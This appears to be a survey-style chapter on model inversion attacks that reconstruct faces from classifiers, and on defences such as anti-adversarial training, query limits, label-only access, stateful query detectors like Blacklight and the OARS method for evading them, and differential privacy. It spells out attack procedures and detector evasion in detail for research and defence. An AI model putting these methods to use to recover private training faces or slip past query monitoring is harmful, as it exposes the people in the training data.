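In the third experiment, Torp and colleagues instead used a statistical selection method to delete 97.8% of the pixels in each photograph before training. This left about 1,100 pixels per image, as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail. The resulting classifier still identified 91.0% of test photographs, and the attack reached 59%. The attack reached 63% against an ordinary classifier with similar accuracy, which was trained on every pixel but stopped early.

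Deleting the pixels therefore gave almost no protection beyond what comes with lower accuracy. The remaining pixels still contain enough information to tell people apart, and the generator fills in the rest using patterns learned from other faces. Some mathematical guarantees would imply unlimited protection for the deleted pixels, but they assume that the attacker's guesses have no systematic bias towards typical faces, and a generator introduces that bias.

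### Training a model to rely on invisible patterns

The features a model uses may explain the leakage if its dependence on the training images doesn't. Torp and colleagues measured how well 18 classifiers withstood small alterations to photographs. Some had no defence, and the others used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, which aim to reduce dependence on the training images. Accuracy on altered and ordinary photographs together closely predicted attack accuracy, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95. Models that leaked less were generally easier to fool with small alterations. In an extreme case, a ResNet-152 defended with TL-DMI got every photograph wrong when each colour value could change by up to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the undefended network still got 90% right.

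A correlation across 18 models could have some other cause, so Torp and colleagues also changed the features deliberately. They call their method anti-adversarial training:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(θ, x, y) + λ min_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y′) ],  y′ ≠ y.

The first term rewards the correct name y for photograph x, as in ordinary training. For the second term, the algorithm picks a wrong name y′ at random, say person 88 for a photograph of person 412. It then looks for a tiny alteration δ that makes the current model answer "person 88", and trains the model to give that answer with more confidence. Adversarial training would instead train the model to answer "person 412". The altered photograph still looks like person 412, so the model can learn to answer "person 88" only by relying on the invisible pattern δ. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

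The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, using the new method for a randomly chosen half. Attack accuracy was 84% for the networks trained the ordinary way and 6.5% for those trained with the new method. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the change in training caused the drop. In a separate comparison, a network with λ = 0.04 still recognised 93.9% of ordinary test photographs, about two percentage points less than an undefended network.

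The defence also makes the network extremely fragile. When each colour value could change by 0.00001, its accuracy fell to 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended network. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, because its smallest step, 1/255, is about 400 times larger. But a network this fragile would almost certainly fail against one-step changes too, and people can't see those either. It would be unsuitable for controlling a door, where somebody may have a reason to submit an altered photograph.

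The experiment shows that a model leaks less when it relies more on invisible patterns, which is only indirect evidence that adversarial training increases leakage by making a model rely on visible ones.

### Blocking one search without removing the information

The relation between robustness and leakage did not hold for defences that work by disrupting the attacker's search. Smith and colleagues suspected that these models contained as much information about faces as the others, but that the standard attack failed to extract it. They compared 13 training conditions, using two network designs and two face collections, and made only two changes to the Plug-and-Play attack.

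The first was the loss. They replaced the Poincaré distance with either ordinary cross-entropy or a version with negative label smoothing. In the second version, the target value for the chosen person is slightly above 1:

q = 1 − α + α/C, with α = −0.05.

For the 530 people in FaceScrub (C = 530), q is about 1.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen person's logit is that person's score minus q. At a score of 0.99, the derivative is −0.06, compared with −0.01 for ordinary cross-entropy, and it never gets closer to zero than −0.05. The search therefore still has a usable gradient when the score is close to 1.

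The second change was to raise the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. The larger steps can carry the search out of a local minimum.

The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows the best result among the standard attack and the two modified versions.

| Training condition | What it does | Standard attack | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Ordinary training | 82.3% | 96.9% |
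| MID | Limits the information passing through the network | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | Penalises dependence on the inputs | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only later layers on private photographs | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | Makes the model overconfident | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | Removes a shortcut between layers | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that shortcut | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| Trap-MID | Plants hidden triggers that mislead the search | 40.1% | 87.3% |
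| MIDRE | Blanks out random parts of training images | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| MixUp | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | Covers changes of up to 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | Covers changes of up to 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| Anti-adversarial training | Favours invisible patterns | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS had looked like one of the best defences. It trains the target model to be overconfident, which leaves the standard attack without useful gradients. With the modified loss and larger steps, attack accuracy against NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Trap-MID trains the model to give a certain label whenever a hidden trigger appears, in the hope that the attack will reconstruct the trigger instead of the face. Attack accuracy against it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, which is higher than the standard attack achieves against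 an undefended model.

Each target model's parameters were the same in every attack, so any additional faces must have come from information already in the model when the standard attack failed to find it. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in defences against evasion, where a missing gradient had been mistaken for robustness.

Even careful researchers can test a defence too weakly. Struppek and colleagues, who developed both NegLS and the Plug-and-Play attack, tested NegLS against cross-entropy and against a higher learning rate, but not against the two together. That combination alone raised attack accuracy to 47%.

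The modified attack gained little against NegLS on CelebA, however, where its accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues also applied the changes to IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's internal layers as well as its latent vector. The changes helped only against NegLS and the two RoLSS variants, and the original settings worked better in the other ten conditions. A developer would need to try several attacks and settings before concluding that a model is private.

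Attack accuracy against anti-adversarial training stayed at 5.8% in this test and never exceeded 11% with the other network design or face dataset. This makes it less likely that the defence only obstructs one way of searching. However, all these attacks follow the target model's gradients, and an attack that uses only scores or labels might behave differently.

### The evaluator can reverse the result

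In the table, the two adversarially trained networks leaked less than the undefended one under the standard attack, which counts against the idea that robustness increases leakage. They also leaked less under the best of the three attacks, so a poor search doesn't explain the result.

Smith and colleagues then scored the same images again with the adversarially trained evaluator mentioned earlier:

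| Target model | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The order is now reversed by a wide margin. Similar reversals occurred on CelebA, where the undefended ResNet-152 scored 52% with the new evaluator and the adversarially trained ones scored 71% and 73%. Results for FaceNet distance, where a lower number means a closer match, were mixed. Reconstructions from the weaker version were closest to the real photographs, and those from the stronger version were furthest away.

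Each evaluator may overrate reconstructions from target models that resemble it. An ordinary evaluator can recognise a person by patterns that people can't see, and a generator may partly reproduce these patterns when it attacks an ordinary target. Some of the 82.3% could therefore be faces that no human would recognise. Ho and colleagues found that such false matches are common. An adversarially trained evaluator would reject some of those images, but it might accept too many reconstructions from a target that relies on the same visible features. It is also less accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, identifying 93.3% of them, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary evaluator.

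The main privacy concern is whether a person could recognise the face, which is a reason to give more weight to the adversarially trained evaluator, because it relies more on visible structure. But a line-up with human judges would be much better evidence, and without one the size of the effect is uncertain. The results do rule out adversarial training as a reliable defence against model inversion, because even the ordinary evaluator recognised 63% of the faces that the best attack recovered from the stronger version.

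### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues also tested whether Torp and colleagues' relation applies to other kinds of training. The original formula predicted attack accuracy poorly for these models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317, so Smith and colleagues fitted a new one to 16 models that had no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. The new formula predicts attack accuracy from a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs with small alterations of three different sizes. They then applied it to 32 models trained in eight other ways, including NegLS, Trap-MID and adversarial training.

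| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R², 32 other models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best of three | Ordinary | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Best of three | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 16 points |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, measured in percentage points of attack accuracy. Better attacks and a different evaluator both improved the predictions, which supports the view that weak attacks had hidden part of the relationship.

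The improvement from the new evaluator is harder to interpret. If an adversarially trained evaluator overestimates leakage from robust targets, it will strengthen the link between robustness and measured leakage even if the real link is unchanged. This objection doesn't apply to the rise from 0.598 to 0.655, which came from better attacks alone. The fit on the original 16 models also got worse, from 0.818 to 0.672, as predictions for the other models improved.

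An error of 16 points is too large for estimating how much a particular model leaks. A robustness test could still help a developer decide which models to examine first, because it does not depend on any one inversion attack. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can reduce leakage without a similar loss of robustness.

### Evidence from attacks that see only outputs

Most of this evidence comes from white-box attacks on face classifiers. A few smaller experiments look at attackers without access to the parameters. Torp and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models and image generators have the same trade-off.

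Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, attacked adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits using only the classifiers' output scores. The attacker had the scores a classifier gave for a private image and trained a separate network to turn such scores back into images. The private images showed the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker trained the network on images of the digits 5 to 9.

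The effect depended on the largest alteration allowed in adversarial training. With a limit of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack did worse than against an ordinary classifier, and some reconstructed 1s looked like 7s. With a limit of 0.3, which allows large, visible changes, the reconstructions improved. An existing attack that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison scored 83.9% at the lower limit and 93.2% at the higher one, while their own attack scored 97.7% and 98.1%. They conclude that strong adversarial training may increase leakage.

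A tentative explanation is that a robust classifier reacts less to noise, so an attacker may be able to train a closer copy of it and use that copy to improve the reconstructions. This doesn't involve the target's gradients, which the attacker can't see. However, handwritten digits are much simpler than faces, and ordinary classifiers already leak them easily.

Quantisation, or rounding a model's internal numbers, is another way to test whether a missing gradient protects the training data. Liu and Zhu found no usable gradient in models rounded to 8 bits. They also rounded ResNet-50 classifiers to 4 bits and attacked them with the reinforcement-driven method of Han and colleagues, which needs only the model's scores. They counted an attack as successful if both the target model and a separate classifier recognised the intended person.

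| Images | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 4 bits | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 79.0% | 74.4% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| Palmprints | 99.0% | 60.1% | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Irises | 95.2% | 21.3% | 90.7% | 34.0% |

Rounding barely affected the attack on faces. It had a much larger effect on irises, but by then the classifier was almost useless. Liu and Zhu suggest that the fine texture of an iris makes recognition more sensitive to rounding. A label-only attack on palmprints succeeded for 20% of people both before and after rounding. More rounding didn't always reduce leakage, as the reinforcement-driven attack on palmprints did slightly better at 4 bits (32%) than at 6 (28%).

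Liu and Zhu then adjusted the rounding to recover accuracy while limiting how far apart the model's responses to different people could move. This worked well for palmprints, where accuracy at 4 bits returned to 96.6% and the reinforcement-driven attack succeeded for only 26% of people. For irises, accuracy returned to 92.7%, but the attack's success rate rose again, to 86.7%.

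## Blocking or limiting outside access to the model

Adversarial training and rounding both change the model. An owner can also leave the model as it is and control who may query it, how often, and how much each response reveals. The strictest measure is to have no outside interface, and the mildest is to answer everyone while watching for suspicious series of queries. These measures remove some of the responses an attacker learns from, but the information about faces stays in the parameters.

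### No outside interface

If the company with the face classifier uses it only on its own premises, an outsider gets neither scores nor labels. A reinforcement-driven attack then has no reward, and a search for person 412 has no output to guide it. Because nobody outside can use the model, this defence may suit a company that recognises its own staff, but not one that sells face recognition.

Some of the model's predictions can still leak out. *Robust Privacy* mentions screens that other people can see, usage logs and actions that follow from a prediction. For example, if a door opens for staff, a person in front of the camera can learn something about how the model classified their face from whether the door opens. This channel is very slow, though. At one attempt every ten seconds, 40,000 attempts would take more than four and a half days without a break.

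The more serious attackers are those who already have the model. An employee may be able to query it freely or copy the file that contains its parameters. Anyone with that file has white-box access, whether they stole it or the owner published it. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, point out that such an attacker can query an offline copy without limit. The owner can't observe those queries or take the parameters back.

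Closing the interface can also come too late. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) describes LOKT, the label-only attack mentioned earlier. LOKT needs the target's labels for 12.66 million generated faces to train its substitute models, but inverting the substitutes takes no further queries, so shutting down the service after the labels are collected doesn't interrupt the attack. In the main test, inverting the substitutes reached an attack accuracy of 93.9%.

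Attackers can copy language models in a similar way. Zhao, Li and colleagues consider it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them (*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, 2025). A copy learns only from the answers the attacker collected, so it may lack much of the private text that the original memorised. The results for LOKT come from face classifiers, so they don't settle whether copied language models lack this text.

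### Vetted users only

If the owner answers only approved customers, strangers get no signal from the model. Approved customers get the same answers as before, so any of them, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts, could still attack it. But vetting lets the owner know who is responsible for each query, and an attacker can't easily open a hundred accounts. Honest users also have to identify themselves and wait for approval, and small customers and independent researchers may not get in.

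Zhao and colleagues explain that companies such as OpenAI and Google usually keep their most advanced language models private to protect their investment, and let customers query them through an interface. They also describe continuing allegations, some of them disputed, that other developers have trained rival models on the answers, which is a form of model extraction. Restricting access also makes inversion harder for outsiders, though that isn't its main purpose.

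### Query limits

A query limit reduces the number of answers an attacker can collect without changing the answers themselves. Kahla and colleagues give Google's image-recognition interface as an example of a service that limits queries per minute, and note that other services may ban users who send an unusually large number of queries.

Suppose the company allows each account 1,000 queries a day. The reinforcement-driven attack needs about 40,000 queries for one person, so a single account would take 40 days. A hundred accounts could together send 100,000 queries a day and finish in under ten hours. The table applies the same limit to other attacks.

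| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only boundary search, one person | 10,000 to 16,000 | 10 to 16 days | 2.4 to 3.8 hours |
| Reinforcement-driven, one person | 40,000 | 40 days | 9.6 hours |
| Network that translates scores into faces, 300 people | 130,000 | 130 days | 31 hours |
| LOKT, 300 people | 12.66 million | 35 years | 127 days |
| Reinforcement-driven, 1,000 people | 40 million | 110 years | 400 days |

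These times assume that each account sends its queries at an even pace, about 42 an hour. If customers can use their daily allowance as fast as they like, the limit does not slow the attack in the second row. Each of the 100 accounts needs only 400 queries, less than one day's allowance, so the attack takes only as long as the service needs to answer them.

A limit therefore protects a whole database better than it protects one person an attacker has singled out. It also works much better with vetting, because its effect depends on how many accounts an attacker can get. A limit of 1,000 would be enough for a small office but not for an airport that checks 50,000 travellers a day. The airport would need an exemption, and an attacker might try to get one too.

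Limits may also lose their effect as attacks become more efficient. Zhao and colleagues report that early extraction attacks on language models took millions of queries, while newer ones use more informative prompts and need far fewer. They warn that an attacker may finish before the defences react.

### Labels without scores

Rounding the confidence scores, the countermeasure from 2015, makes the model's answers less detailed. Returning only the label is stricter and removes the score that most black-box attacks try to raise. But customers then cannot tell a match at 0.93 from one at 0.35, so they cannot send the doubtful one to a human.

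Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) report in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* that hiding a model's scores is common, but they reconstructed inputs from its labels alone. Their method uses the target model's error rate to estimate how far typical records lie from the decision boundary, turns those distances into artificial scores, and trains an inversion network on them. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) describes another method, in which the attacker asks the target model to label public images and uses the results to train a diffusion model. The diffusion model can then turn random noise into an image for a chosen label without further search.

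BREP-MI, the attack from Kahla and colleagues, recovers a direction from labels alone. It relies on the idea that the most typical face of person 412 lies far from any point where the label changes. The attack starts from a latent vector z whose face the model already labels "person 412". It then picks N random directions u₁ to u_N, usually 32, and tests the faces at a distance R from z in each direction. Let φ_n be 0 if the label is still "person 412" and −1 if it has changed. The estimated direction is

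g = (1/N) Σ φ_n u_n,

and the attack moves z a short way along g. Only the faces with a different label count, and the minus sign pushes z away from them. If 8 of the 32 faces get another name and most of those 8 have a narrower nose, the next face will have a broader one. When all 32 faces keep the label, the attack makes R 30% larger and tests again. The final result is the vector with the largest radius at which every test succeeded.

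HopSkipJump, the evasion attack described earlier, uses a similar average of random directions but stays close to the boundary. BREP-MI moves away from it.

Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, the gradient estimate g points in almost the same direction as the true gradient once the radius R is large enough. For deep networks, the estimate improves as R increases up to a certain point, then gets worse. Their results on FaceNet64, a face recognition network trained on the 1,000 private CelebA identities, show the same pattern. The query counts here are the average number of rounds multiplied by 32, excluding the queries needed to find a starting face.

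| Radius | Average queries to reach it | Share of people for whom the attack reached it | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1,200 | 100% | 23% |
| 4.39 | 5,000 | 100% | 56% |
| 7.43 | 10,800 | 100% | 72% |
| 9.65 | 16,100 | 97% | 78% |
| 12.55 | 23,900 | 71% | 80% |
| 16.31 | 30,100 | 20% | 70% |

The table also suggests that an attacker limited to about 5,000 queries per person would still get more than half of the faces right.

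The label-only attack reached 75.7% on this network, compared with 82% for the white-box attack KED-MI and 32% for GMI, also white-box. With a generator trained on FFHQ, the label-only attack reached 46% and KED-MI 48%.

### Training a copy on labels

LOKT recovers the missing signal by a different method. The simplest way to copy the target model would be to have it label public photographs and train a new classifier on them. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this, an attack on the copy reached only 5.9%. Some private individuals resemble few people in the public photographs, so the copy is trained on hardly any examples labelled with their names.

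Nguyen and colleagues therefore train a generator and a classifier together. The generator receives a name and produces a face to match, the target labels that face, and the classifier learns from the target's label. The generator learns to produce faces that the classifier labels with the requested name. As it improves, it supplies examples of the people who were missing before. The accuracy of the same white-box attack against the copy rose from 5.9% to 42.1%. A stronger attack, run on three more networks that learned from another 500,000 labelled faces, raised it to 93.9%.

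A copy can recover the target's confidence scores even though it was not trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn the general patterns that many examples share, so faces that clearly show a person's typical features get high scores early in training. The target tends to give the same faces high scores, so a search for a face that the copy scores very highly usually finds one that the target scores highly too.

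The table compares LOKT with BREP-MI in the tests that Nguyen and colleagues ran. BiDO and MID are the training defences described earlier.

| Target model | Private photographs | BREP-MI | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64 | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% |
| FaceNet64, generator trained on FFHQ | CelebA | 43.0% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-152 | CelebA | 71.5% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-152, 128 by 128 pixels | CelebA | 50.3% | 70.6% |
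| FaceNet64 | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| FaceNet64 | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Defended with BiDO | CelebA | 37.4% | 60.7% |
| Defended with MID | CelebA | 39.2% | 60.3% |

Online workers also preferred LOKT's images, choosing them 64% of the time when shown five real photographs of a person and one reconstruction from each attack. The comparison shows which image was the better likeness, but not whether anyone could have identified the person from it.

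Nguyen and colleagues count 17.98 million queries for BREP-MI on FaceNet64, or about 60,000 for each of 300 people. Kahla and colleagues give 10,000 to 16,000 per person. The difference probably arises because the attack must first find a starting face and stops only after 1,000 rounds without progress, which take another 32,000 queries. LOKT's total of 12.66 million is lower, but the attacker has to make most of those queries even to reconstruct one face.

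A model's owner can also alter its output probabilities before releasing them. Liu and Zhu tested a defence that does this, called SSD, on an iris classifier they had rounded to an average of 4.5 bits. SSD cut the success rate of the BREP-MI attack from 63% to 37%, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%.

### Giving nearby inputs the same answer

BREP-MI depends on small changes to the input that flip the model's label. *Robust Privacy*, from January 2026, describes a way to keep the label constant around each input. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same label to every input within distance R of x.

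Suppose an observer knows that a user submitted one of two such inputs and sees only the label. The observer's chance of guessing which one it was is at most

1/2 + α/2.

With α = 0.01, that is 50.5%, barely better than tossing a coin.

To get this property, the service adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the amount of noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then

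R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. More noise or a clearer majority gives a larger neighbourhood. This is a form of robustness, but it comes from the vote and doesn't require retraining the model.

*Robust Privacy* reports a test of BREP-MI against FaceNet64, with 100 of the 1,000 CelebA identities as targets. The service classified 100 noisy copies of each query and always returned a label. For comparison, a second defence sometimes replaced the correct label with a random one.

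| Defence | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Vote, σ = 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| Vote, σ = 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| Vote, σ = 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
| Vote, σ = 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |
| Random label for 5% of queries | 71% | 95.4% |

At σ = 0.10, attack accuracy fell to 4%, presumably with a further loss of model accuracy. The vote works much better than occasional random labels, whose effect averages out over thousands of queries. Its main drawback is the computation required, since every query takes 100 runs of the model. With only 10 copies at σ = 0.08, attack accuracy was higher (12%) and model accuracy was lower (78.3%).

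These results don't follow from the guarantee, which covers a much smaller change than the attack makes. Suppose σ is 0.05 and all 100 copies get the same label. A label with a true probability of 0.955 would win all 100 votes about 1% of the time, so the service can set p_A to about 0.955 and p_B to 0.045, which gives a radius of about 0.085. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If they run from 0 to 1, this radius allows an average change of about a fifth of 1/255 per value. BREP-MI compares different generated faces, which almost certainly lie much further apart. The guarantee also concerns the image a user submits, so it doesn't limit what thousands of answers reveal about the training photographs.

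The measured drop is still large, but the test has other limits. The unprotected model recognised all 1,000 test photographs, whereas similar CelebA classifiers usually recognise around 90% of new ones, so the loss of accuracy on new photographs could be different. BREP-MI also ran with its recommended settings, but an attacker who knew about the vote might start with a larger radius.

Copying of the model is probably the bigger problem. *Robust Privacy* also reports a model extraction test on CIFAR-10, in which the copy lost accuracy mainly when the protected model did too. An attacker can still learn the overall shape of the model's decisions from its labels for widely different images. LOKT learns from such labels, so it might succeed against a defence that stops BREP-MI.

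### Recognising an attack by its queries

The mildest measure is to monitor queries for series that suggest an attack, while leaving normal answers unchanged. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for evasion. An evasion attacker typically submits thousands of slightly different versions of one photograph, which ordinary customers rarely do. A system that stores earlier queries can detect the similarity even if each image looks harmless.

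The 2019 system kept a separate history for each account and banned an account when it found an attack, but an attacker can continue with another account. In later tests, ordinary attacks got past it using 2 to 21 accounts on average. Vetting would make accounts harder to get, but a determined attacker could probably still get two or three.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then divides the image into short overlapping segments and computes a hash of each, a number that changes completely if the segment changes at all. A CIFAR-10 image produces 3,053 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps 50 as a fingerprint. If more than 25 of those 50 match the fingerprint of an earlier query, the service refuses to answer. Each hash also depends on a secret random value,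 so an attacker can't calculate the fingerprint in advance.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five evasion attacks on four image classifiers. It usually flagged an attack within two to seven queries, although one slow attack took up to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

Blacklight clears its memory regularly, for example once a day. An attacker could stop after each refusal and continue after the next reset, but even the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years this way.

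Ordinary test images are more varied than the images many services receive. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, ran Blacklight on 100 harmless series of stills from fixed cameras. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. A face recognition camera at an entrance also produces many nearly identical pictures, so a detector like Blacklight could cause the entrance system to refuse people it should admit.

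### Attacks that learn from refusals

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated Blacklight with OARS, an attack also used against the misdirecting defence described earlier. Blacklight refuses queries that are too similar to each other, so OARS uses early refusals to estimate how far apart queries must be, then keeps later queries just far enough apart to get answers.

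Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks. One of their targets was a classifier that recognises 307 celebrities. Without OARS, Blacklight stopped all six attacks completely.

| Attack | Responses used | Goal | Success with OARS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | A chosen wrong name | 100% | 7,719 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong name | 96% | 211 |
| QEBA | Labels | A chosen wrong name | 93% | 8,931 |
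| HopSkipJump | Labels | A chosen wrong name | 77% | 31,512 |
| SurFree | Labels | Any wrong name | 98% | 167 |
| Boundary | Labels | Any wrong name | 73% | 1,974 |

Randomly rotating, shifting or enlarging each image without learning from the refusals helped the attacker much less. Five of the six attacks failed every time, and the sixth, Square, succeeded in only 14% of cases.

Blacklight makes attacks more expensive. The NES attack took about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 against a defended one. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra cost per attack, at commercial services' prices, ranges from less than $1 to about $18.

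A stricter detector would also refuse more honest users. On about a million ordinary images, tightening Blacklight's similarity threshold raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly refuse 9,000 instead of 2,000. Even with the tighter threshold, every OARS attack succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this conflict is general. They derive upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false alarm rate.

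A service could hide its refusals by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because an attacker could learn to recognise random answers from their distribution. Random labels could also help an attacker directly, since an unaltered photograph submitted twice might receive a wrong label.

Other attacks avoid detection by varying their queries from the start. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a randomised attack that Blacklight never detected, although Blacklight caught competing attacks in at least 95% of cases.

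Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that also tracks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the sequence of scores. Stills from a camera resemble each other but don't depend on the model's answers. The detector therefore uses a stricter similarity test than Blacklight and then discards series without this pattern. On each of two image collections, it caught all 100 attack series and flagged none of 300 harmless ones.

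Two OARS attacks, based on HopSkipJump and Boundary, also failed against the first stage of this detector, with neither succeeding on any of 20 images per collection within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues probably ran less effective versions of the attacks than Feng and colleagues did. In the same experiment, both attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues also didn't test NES, which had beaten Blacklight almost every time.

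### What query detection could do against inversion

All these detection experiments concern evasion, and model inversion may be harder to detect. An evasion attack has to end with an image close to a particular photograph, so at least some of its queries must resemble each other. A model inversion attacker trying to learn what person 412 looks like has no photograph to match and can spread the queries more widely.

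Some inversion attacks are probably easier to detect than others. BREP-MI tests groups of 32 faces around one latent vector, and the faces in its first groups are the closest together. The agent in the reinforcement-driven attack starts with varied faces but submits increasingly similar ones as its policy settles. A detector might notice either attack, although both could adapt.

LOKT would probably be the hardest attack to detect by looking for similar queries. Its queries are faces of many different people, and it works better when they are varied, so they might look much like a busy customer's traffic. A limit on total queries would be a more direct obstacle, because the attack needs millions of them before it can continue offline.

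## Training with differential privacy

Query limits and detectors stop helping once an attacker has stolen the face classifier's parameters, because the attacker no longer needs the service. Differential privacy is applied earlier, during training, and limits how much the finished parameters can depend on any one training record.

### A bet on one record

Differential privacy needs randomness in training. Without it, an attacker who knew all the other records could train the model twice, with and without a particular photograph, and see which version matched the released model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) describe a similar attack in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Randomized training can produce many different models from the same photographs, some more likely than others.

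A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be the set of models that give a certain photograph of person 412 a score above 0.9, and suppose that training without this photograph produces such a model 10% of the time. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, training with the photograph can produce one at most 27% of the time, because the formula multiplies the 10% by e, which is about 2.72. At ε = 8, the formula multiplies the 10% by almost 3,000, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit.

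The definition also limits what an attacker can win by betting on a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the photograph was in the training data. If the attacker starts from even odds and δ is 0, nothing in the model can shift those odds by more than a factor of e^ε. The attacker's certainty is therefore at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

In the worst case, an attacker can be 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

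The term δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. A procedure that published each of the company's 30,000 photographs with probability 1/30,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/30,000, yet it would expose one photograph on average. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) consider that meaningful protection against membership inference requires ε of about 1 and δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

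### Clipping, adding noise and keeping count

In ordinary training, each photograph produces a gradient with one number for each parameter, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters using the sum of these gradients. An unusual photograph can have a large gradient and so leave a clear trace in the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard algorithm for private training, prevents this.

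At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch, including each record with the same probability q. It then clips each record's gradient, shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. Adding or removing one record can then change the sum of the batch's clipped gradients by at most 1.

Finally, the algorithm adds noise to the total:

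g = Σ clip_C(∇ℓ(θ, z)) + N(0, C²σ²I).

Here z is a record in the batch, ℓ is the loss and θ is the current parameters. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation Cσ to each number in the gradient. The noise is large enough to obscure the contribution of any single photograph, but a pattern shared by hundreds of photographs still stands out. Because the noise does not grow with the batch size, private training works best with very large batches.

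Every step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and the developer has to add up these losses. After T steps, ε is roughly proportional to

q √(T log(1/δ)) / σ.

Doubling the noise halves ε, and training for four times as many steps doubles ε. The formula shows only how ε scales, so developers calculate the figure they publish with accounting software that computes tighter numerical bounds.

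### Why the attacker's method doesn't matter

The guarantee covers the parameters. The classifier computes every score or label from those parameters without using the training photographs again, so the guarantee also covers anything an attacker computes from its answers. This property is known as post-processing.

For the same reason, the limit does not depend on the number of queries. The reinforcement-driven attack makes about 40,000 per person and LOKT makes 12.66 million in total, but neither can reveal more about a single record than the limit allows. The limit also holds if the attacker adjusts the attack after every response, has all the parameters or uses a method that nobody has invented yet. Query detectors and defences that disrupt the attacker's gradient provide no such guarantee, because a new attack can get around them.

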